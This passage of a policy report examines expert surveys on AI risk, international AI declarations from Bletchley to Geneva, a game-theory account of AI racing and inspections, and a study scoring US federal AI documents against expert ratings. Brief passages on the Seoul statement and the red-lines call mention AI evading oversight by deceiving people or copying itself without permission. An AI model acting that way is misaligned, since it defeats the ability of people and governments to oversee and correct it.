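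Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the answers matched the median on a five-point scale and at least 90% were within one point of it. They did not test for consensus on severity, because each expert had given a range of probabilities instead of a single score. The study's figures for the chances of catastrophe are therefore averages, and the experts may not agree on them.

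The experts agreed on much about vulnerability and responsibility. For nearly every risk, they rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5. Developers and public authorities got the same high scores for responsibility, while the public mostly got 2 or 3. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Of 14 industries, they rated information, national security and finance as the most exposed. Agreement was strongest at the extremes. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the consensus test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

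Saeri and colleagues note that in aviation and medicine, as in AI, the people in danger are not the people in charge. In those industries, mandatory standards, inspections and liability for damage give companies a reason to be careful. Such mechanisms are new or missing in AI, and a developer that slows down for safety bears the losses alone, even though everyone benefits.

This agreement did not extend to priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, with 26.8% of the experts putting them among their three biggest worries, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top worry got only about twice that share. Some worries also ranked differently in the severity scores. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the worries but twentieth in severity, perhaps because experts scored severity only for risks in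 their own field but could choose any risk as a worry.

### What a 21% chance of catastrophe means

Nobody has measured how often AI causes catastrophes, so the percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and an average can hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 5% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 13.5%, although nine of the ten estimates are below 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks with no precedent.

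The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different events. The researchers first set the financial limit at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Two experts may both have reached 12%, one thinking of a costly but survivable loss and the other of a million deaths. The answer format may also have raised the numbers, since people who divide points among several boxes tend to put a few in each. This could help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5% even with pragmatic measures.

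It would also be a mistake to combine the percentages. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion because the catastrophes are probably linked and they never asked about the combined chance. They do argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But this argument relies on giving the panel's beliefs the same weight as an engineer's measured failure rate, which isn't justified.

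The panel may also not represent experts as a whole. The researchers could track 826 invitations, and only 163 of those people (20%) took part. The other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

Estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on who is asked. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a debate at Harvard University gave an average answer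 of 50.5% to a similar question before the event. The audience's decision to attend explains only part of the gap, because the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

### Forecasts that can be checked

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, and forecasting panels provide more recent figures. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions scientists, executives, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. The Delphi study collected its answers in autumn 2025, so its respondents might answer differently today.

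LEAP's experts also disagree widely. In 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The review also warns that the wording of a question can substantially change experts' answers.

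Some of LEAP's questions are too vague to check. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, develops cures for cancer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. An expert who expects AI to outcompete software engineers but not to cure cancer has no obvious way to answer. One reader compared the announcement with the full report and objected that the announcement misdescribed the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round that included more concrete questions, such as how much cybercrime will cost and when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

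Critics of expert surveys often trust superforecasters more than specialists, who tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events. A tournament that began in 2022 allows a limited comparison of the two groups. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025.

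This equal record doesn't settle whose estimates of disaster are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who predict well over several years hold different views about long-term risks. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below their own panel's figures. Much of the difference arises because the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while their Delphi study required only one million.

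### What experts expect from regulators

Experts can agree that AI is dangerous without expecting governments to deal with the danger. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of what foreign policy experts expected by 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, invited its own members and those of a partner network, and received 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Many also worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated firms turn the rules to their own benefit.

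The respondents disagreed about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. About 46% expected only a few, 54% expected dozens of countries and organisations, and few chose the middle of the scale. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two groups disagree about how AI will progress. If better models keep requiring more computing power and data, only a few rich companies and states can afford them. If new methods make good models small and cheap, many more can. Regulators would need to know which is right, because a rule aimed at a handful of companies works only if few others can build the most advanced AI.

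The respondents were knowledgeable about world politics, but only 39% rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI. Of those who stated their location, 84% lived in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were at least 65. Only 32% of this oldest group expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, the overall result would have reversed, with about 57% expecting a few actors to dominate. The pessimism about governance depends less on who responded because the majority was so large, but it is a prediction. CFR's headline for its summary, "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", partly turns this forecast for 2035 into a judgment about the present. More than 70% of respondents also thought that a serious accident would make governance more coherent.

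European specialists expressed a similar doubt in a smaller study from 2024. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Policy Delphi, a variant that aims to bring out disagreements about policy instead of reducing them. They asked officials, academics, campaigners and a few people from industry to rate how desirable and how likely possible developments in European AI policy were. The experts often thought the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a larger role in decisions, were less likely to happen. They largely agreed that the long-term success of AI regulation would depend more on how well authorities apply and enforce it than on its technical details or scope.

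Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, but only 29 responded, and only 12 of those answered both rounds. Nineteen people took part in the second round, so agreement among 16 was enough for "high" consensus, which the researchers set at more than 80%. New people could join halfway through, and nobody saw the earlier results in full, so participants had less chance to change their minds than in an ordinary Delphi study. The gap between what experts want and what they expect still suggests that, even if they all agreed on a remedy, many would doubt that governments would adopt it.

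### How joint reports produce agreement

Unlike a set of survey answers, a joint report gives governments a text they can cite. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the report and leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists check early drafts, and then a fuller draft goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of that panel.

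The panel advises but has no veto. The writers have full discretion over the text, so governments cannot delete an unwelcome finding. In return, the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of those governments, or even of every contributor. These terms, and the absence of policy recommendations, allow opponents to work together. The writing group included Bommasani and Casper, who disagreed about how much evidence should be required before making a rule, and Kapoor, a critic of extinction-risk estimates.

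The report's choice of topics limits what it can show about experts' priorities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the new one concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. Bengio explains that the narrower scope leaves broader questions to other bodies, including a new UN panel. The omissions therefore don't mean that experts have stopped worrying about those topics. Environmental harm is one of the five risks for which the Delphi panel's estimates stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures.

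The United States backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but declined to support the final version, as Bengio confirmed. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements more generally. American researchers still helped write the report, so the decision did little harm to its science. It did more harm politically, because the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has not accepted the report as a shared starting point.

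Researchers from American and Chinese companies worked together on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's government hosted the meeting behind it in May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The priorities include better tests of whether AI can help attackers, ways to stop users from removing safeguards from freely downloadable models, and ways to keep control of AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The contributors gave society's ability to withstand harm more weight than it had in the 2025 version, because attempts at prevention had failed too often.

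Experts can agree on research priorities relatively easily, since better safety research can help every company and country with little sacrifice from any of them. The contributors in Singapore recognised that research alone would not be enough. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. For sexual abuse images of children, they considered the science comparatively mature and thought the main obstacle was the lack of common standards and adoption.

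These texts are also less independent than they appear. At least four people, including Casper, worked on both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus and also co-wrote the Delphi study. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but agreement among these three documents should count for less than agreement among three separate groups.

### A proposal to build consensus

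Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that the existing reports mostly summarise evidence and that scientists have no established process for resolving their disagreements. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to provide one. The conference could start with a standing working group, a category for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

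Bommasani's model is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Its scientists debate until they agree instead of voting, and where they cannot agree, they use fixed terms for degrees of certainty. Governments review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that impede real laws. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by "state of the art" methods, but experts have not agreed on which tests qualify. His other example is the dispute over using computing power as a threshold.

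Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and would address only questions that depend on scientific expertise. Others would say that AI researchers disagree too much. He points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who dispute the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

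He also concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, although he believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, and that the search for consensus can lead scientists to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones, which is where AI experts disagree most. The proposal therefore looks more promising for choosing tests than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

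Bommasani left the UN's scientific panel on AI out of his comparison because its function was still unclear. The panel has since published its first report, which informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel therefore has a direct audience among governments, which a conference of researchers would lack.

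### Which kind of agreement exists

Experts broadly agree that AI poses serious risks. Even some well-known sceptics of extreme scenarios accept that criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. Agreement is strongest about the kinds of harm people have already suffered.

Experts agree less about how large the risks are, and more discussion may not resolve their differences. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of extinction risk because neither past cases nor a tested theory supports them. Several of the European experts were more concerned about harms in the near and medium term, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, than about threats to human survival. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces. Better data could eventually settle the dispute about jobs, but would do less to settle whether any estimate of an unprecedented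 event can be trusted.

Experts agree on remedies only in general terms. They largely agree that developers and governments should act, that authorities must enforce the rules they adopt, and that safety research needs more support. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Some of the remaining disagreement is about values. For example, experts differ over whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do, and data cannot settle that question for a legislature. A minister can therefore cite the experts as a reason to introduce a bill, but will find much less agreement on what to put in it.

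## What governments have agreed to in declarations and summits

Since 2023, governments have signed a series of joint texts on AI. None of the texts in the table creates a legal duty. When a summit text omits a warning that the previous summit's text included, either an important government has stopped accepting the warning or the new host wanted to discuss something else.

| Text | Who agreed | Risks singled out | Main undertaking |
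|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Cooperate on research and develop national policies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Work out at what point a risk becomes severe |
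| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Digital divides, energy use | Make AI open, inclusive and ethical |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None, only "potential security aspects" | Take note of voluntary projects |
| Geneva co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | No signatories; 163 countries sent delegations | Unequal access to AI, harm to children | None |

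### How the warnings faded

Britain organised the first summit, at Bletchley Park, around the most capable models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Their promises were much weaker. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangers. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, once in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, so each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

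A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and several AI companies issued a separate statement on testing new models, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023). China was not part of this group.

Governments went furthest in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and the next day a larger group of ministers agreed on a more detailed statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The ministers described two "severe risks": a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless developers add safeguards.

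An agreed threshold could have been the first step towards a substantive rule, because a law can forbid releasing a model that crosses it. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as a commitment by 27 nations. But the ministers had only stated "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, which a government can fulfil by holding a few meetings. The regulatory news service MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement. Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul about managing these risks.

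The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds. Its final statement did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States gave no official reason, but Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

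The Law Gazette observed that the two countries had apparently refused to sign for opposite reasons, Britain because the text was too vague and the United States because it disliked regulation. Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners, though the prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. The list of signatories alone is therefore a poor guide to which governments want stricter rules.

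Both countries returned to the list in New Delhi, alongside China and Russia. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how India shifted attention from the dangers of frontier models to economic and social development. The text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety". Governments at Bletchley had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" "especially urgent", whereas in New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" "remains important". The sentences are so alike that the drafters probably started from the older one and replaced "risks" with "security aspects".

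AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said on the summit's last day, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He could still endorse the declaration because it imposes no rules on anyone. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 endorsing countries and organisations. The declaration has the weakest text and attracted far more signatures than Bletchley or Seoul, which fits the finding from environmental treaties that demanding agreements deter some states from joining. India also invited a wider group of countries, so the weaker wording may explain only part of the increase.

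The softer wording does not prove that governments worry less, since several have put concerns into their own rules that they left out of their joint declarations. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, finds the same four concerns in the national policies of very different countries: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It calls these the risks "nobody disputes", although it also describes the fourth as the most debated.

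### The United Nations: a panel and a dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. But when countries discussed AI at the UN that September, only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

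The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026 but declined to recommend policies. The Dialogue that followed ended with a summary by its two chairs, not a text that governments negotiated. The chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. They concern AI's promise for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights (especially the protection of children) and the need for international cooperation. None mentions weapons or loss of control.

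Brookings reports that in the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing power) first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. This is a reasonable choice for most governments, because their countries have no frontier developers to restrain but can gain a great deal from training and cheaper computing.

Participants in the Dialogue were divided even on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars consider access to AI the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

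António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked for much more in his opening speech, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods for testing them. He also wanted international law to ban weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. The Dialogue has little time to work on any of this. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

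China and the United States have each gathered their own partners. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country joined, and participants at a Brookings meeting thought it offered no clear commitments. The two powers could still agree on a text about growth in September, when ministers from the G20, a group of major economies that includes both, issued a consensus statement supporting innovation, as the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) recounts.

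### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, including several Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines", meaning AI behaviors and uses that would be prohibited. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. They asked governments to decide the final list by the end of 2026 and called for strong enforcement.

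Governments have not agreed on red lines, with less than a month left before the deadline. Guterres made "red lines" one of his four priorities in Geneva, but he was referring to human rights and to keeping people responsible for decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, rather than to the proposal. According to eTrade for all, panellists at the Dialogue also wanted red lines based on human rights. The chairs did not include red lines among the areas of convergence, and the next session is five months after the deadline.

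### The binding exception

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty binds signatories only if they ratify it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it still lacked these a year after it opened.

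The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Countries that join must assess such risks and give people a way to challenge serious violations. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each country may apply the convention's rules directly or choose different measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research.

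Negotiators could agree on binding duties partly because many of the countries already had similar ones under human rights law. The treaty requires them to extend those protections to AI, but not to give up a military or commercial advantage. It sets no specific limit on models that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape human control, the dangers that ministers in Seoul called severe.

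### Why governments can share a fear and still race

Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing advanced AI. Each can restrain itself, by delaying dangerous models until they are safe, or race ahead. In the table, A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Countries A and B both prefer joint restraint (a payoff of 3 each) to a race (2 each). But each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both leaders could sincerely sign a declaration that the race is dangerous without changing these payoffs.

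Now suppose each country can inspect the other, and has a 90% chance of discovering a secret race early enough to catch up. Each promises not to race unless it catches the other racing. A country that cheats gets 4 only 10% of the time. Otherwise both end up racing and it gets 2, so it averages 2.2. The other country, which keeps its promise, averages 1.9.

| | B restrains unless it catches A | B races |
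|---|---|---|
| **A restrains unless it catches B** | 3, 3 | 1.9, 2.2 |
| **A races** | 2.2, 1.9 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now stable, because a country that abandons it lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2.2. But it isn't guaranteed, because if A expects B to race regardless, A still does slightly better by racing (2 instead of 1.9). The two governments still have to reach an agreement before inspections can protect it.

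How reliable the inspections must be depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. If T is the value of racing alone, R of joint restraint and P of a race between both, restraint is stable when the chance of detection q satisfies

q > (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers above, q must be above 50%. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, perhaps because even a short lead brought lasting military dominance, q would have to be above 90%. Governments that expect a decisive lead would therefore need near-perfect inspections.

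Such inspections would be hard to design. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are computing. South Korea and China both use about 10²⁶ calculations in training as a reference point for the most advanced models, and GCSP's commentary suggests building an international threshold around this figure. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on a model's abilities, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer calculations.

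The first table is also based on the assumption that a country racing alone comes out ahead. If leaders believed that a country racing alone would probably lose control of its own systems, they might value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. Joint restraint would then be stable even without inspectors. Expert consensus could help convince leaders of this risk, but experts would have to agree on how large the danger is and that it would also affect the racing country.

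Governments have less reason to cheat on agreements about some dangers. For example, neither the United States nor China gains when terrorists obtain a powerful model. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from such groups. A binding agreement on this looks more promising than one on a general slowdown, though a country whose companies publish their models for anyone to download would have to accept some limits on that practice.

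The tables leave out other countries and the companies. If a third country keeps racing, restraint is less valuable to the first two, and a government under pressure from its own companies may care less about the joint result than the tables show. Most of the governments on the New Delhi list have no frontier developer, so they could accept strict limits without giving up much, but their restraint would barely slow the race.

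### Do soft agreements build institutions that later rules use?

Defenders of summits reply that nobody should expect a treaty at the start. GCSP's commentary argues that countries almost never begin with a comprehensive system for a new technology, and instead take narrow, practical steps and build on them, as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease control. Aviation is a poor example because governments adopted a broad, binding treaty on air navigation in 1919, when passenger flights had barely begun. The argument can still be tested on AI, because the summits created an institution.

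In Seoul, leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of public bodies that study AI safety. The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the EU, and several members have since tested models together. It has continued through a change of government in the United States. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the network dropped "safety" from its own name in December 2025.

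The reply would be right if later rules gave these bodies work that depended on what they had built together. So far there is little evidence that they have. The EU's AI Office, a member of the network, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but its powers come from the Act, which the European Parliament approved two months before the Seoul summit. Britain's institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model.

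In the United States, CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But when the president set up the voluntary scheme for early government access in June 2026, he gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. CAISI's parent body has only a consultative role, and Brookings notes that it is unclear whether the scheme will use CAISI's evaluations. The White House Accord of September 2026, another set of voluntary commitments, relies on outside auditors.

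The summits' scientific work has had a clearer influence on law. According to the discussion that Brookings summarised, the AI incident reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The state can enforce these rules, although the summit produced no binding commitments. California might have passed a similar law without the report, since it had also commissioned its own experts.

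The network could become more useful if the United States and China ever negotiate limits on AI, because inspectors would need tests that both sides trust. Its members have practised running the same tests on the same models and comparing the results. But China, whose agreement would matter most to the Americans, was not a founding member and so had no part in designing those tests.

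## What AI laws cover, and whose evidence regulators receive

A law or an executive order normally sets out who must do what about a danger, whereas a declaration can only warn of it. Researchers have therefore begun to compare the risks that experts fear with the risks that official texts address, and language models now let them do this for hundreds of documents at once.

### Scoring 684 federal documents

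*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It compares 684 US federal documents on AI with the ratings in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. Three people worked on both studies. The documents, which include statutes, bills, executive orders and agency papers, come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and similar texts run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each document's last major step, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, so the sample excludes the June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models.

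A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every document and gave it a score from 1 to 3 for each of the Delphi study's 24 risks and 14 industries:

- 1: the document does not mention the risk or industry.
- 2: the document mentions it in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures.
- 3: the document sets out explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention the risk. Depth is the share of those documents that scored a 3. For example, 112 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, a breadth of 16%, and 48 of the 112 contain detailed measures, a depth of 43%.

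### Equally severe risks, unequal treatment

The Delphi panel gave nearly equal scores to the five risks it rated most severe. If federal documents reflected those scores, they would cover all five about equally.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 | 43% |
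| False information | 91 | 25 | 27% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 5% |

Competitive dynamics, the danger of an AI race, appears in twelve times as many documents as power centralisation, but only about one in six of those documents contain detailed measures against it. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in fewer than half as many documents as competitive dynamics, yet more of those documents contain detailed measures. Power centralisation was the experts' second most common worry, but only one of the 684 documents covers it in detail.

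Existing institutions probably explain part of this pattern. The federal government already has agencies for defence, export controls and cybersecurity, so a legislator who worries about AI-assisted attacks can give an existing office a new task. Hung and colleagues similarly observe that privacy and system security, which fit established areas of regulation, tend to receive wider coverage. No agency has the job of slowing a race between AI companies, and a rule to slow it would conflict with the government's aim of staying ahead of China.

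Several other risks rarely appear. Inequality and unemployment have 36 mentions and 7 detailed treatments, while environmental harm has 38 mentions and 2 detailed treatments. The Delphi panel expected both risks, like power centralisation, to remain high even with pragmatic measures. Only 9 documents mention the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. By contrast, 332 documents, almost half, mention security weaknesses in AI systems.

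Most mentions of a risk are brief. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it contain detailed measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that drafters may have kept the wording loose so that it would not go out of date, or may have wanted to acknowledge a risk without committing anyone to act. The length of a passage does not show which explanation is correct.

The figures for weapons and cyberattacks may be wrong, because an appendix to the study swaps the definitions of that category and fraud. This may be only a printing error, which would not affect the counts. But if the model used the swapped definitions, the correct figures for weapons and cyberattacks would be 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments, making the contrast with power centralisation even larger.

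### The divergence formula

Hung and colleagues also asked whether federal documents pay attention to the industries that experts consider most vulnerable. For each pair of a risk and an industry, they calculate

divergence = (v − 1)/4 − s

Here v is the experts' median rating, from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable the industry is to that risk. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. The industry's share, s, is the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the industry.

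For example, the experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to fraud, so v is 5 and the first term is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention AI-assisted fraud, only 20% also mention finance, so s is 0.20 and the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The divergence would be zero if all of those documents mentioned finance.

To get one score for an industry, the researchers square its divergences for all 24 risks, average the squares and take the square root. This gives extra weight to large divergences. An industry with divergences of 0.5 and 0.5 on two risks would score 0.50, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.64. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a divergence still adds to the score when the industry receives more attention than its rating suggests.

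Finance has the largest gap of any industry between how vulnerable the experts consider it and how often the documents mention it. The experts' median rating was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents in any broad area of risk mention finance. Public administration has one of the smallest gaps. More than half the documents in every area mention it, though the experts usually considered it less vulnerable than other industries. Two-thirds of the documents that mention public administration or national security describe measures for them in detail, while the share for every other industry is below half. Federal politicians may find it easier to give instructions to federal agencies than to banks or hospitals.

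A second version of the score takes depth into account. It replaces s with

coverage = √(s × d′), where d′ = 0.1 + 0.9d

and d is the share of the documents mentioning both the risk and the industry that contain detailed measures. The 0.1 ensures that a brief mention counts for something. Suppose d for finance and fraud is 39%, the figure for finance as a whole. Then d′ is 0.45, coverage is √(0.20 × 0.45) = 0.30 and the divergence is 0.70. This is lower than the 0.80 in the first version, although most of the documents lack detailed measures. The reason is that the square root falls between s and d′, so it raises the coverage figure whenever d′ is larger than s. The two versions are therefore useful for ranking industries but not for saying how large a gap is. Finance and health care have the largest gaps in the second version.

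### How much the gaps prove

The formula makes nearly all the scores positive. An industry rated 5 has a gap unless every document on the risk mentions it. A bill against AI-generated robocalls that does not mention banks would widen the gap for finance, even if it prevented much bank fraud. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the scores only rank industries against one another and do not measure how much regulation is missing.

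The archive also leaves out most general law. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI, and banks and hospitals work under detailed rules that predate chatbots. Congress may have written few AI rules for banks because banking regulators already have broad powers over them. The finance result is therefore a reason to check whether existing rules are adequate, but it doesn't prove that they aren't. Hung and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI creates problems in finance and medicine that general rules may miss, such as decisions nobody can explain. Competition law also applies to AI companies without naming them, so the count of 21 documents understates how much law bears on power centralisation. But competition law would do little to stop a government from using AI to entrench itself.

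The industry at risk may also not be the one that needs a new duty. A law requiring developers to block requests for scam messages would help banks without mentioning them, so the formula would not count it.

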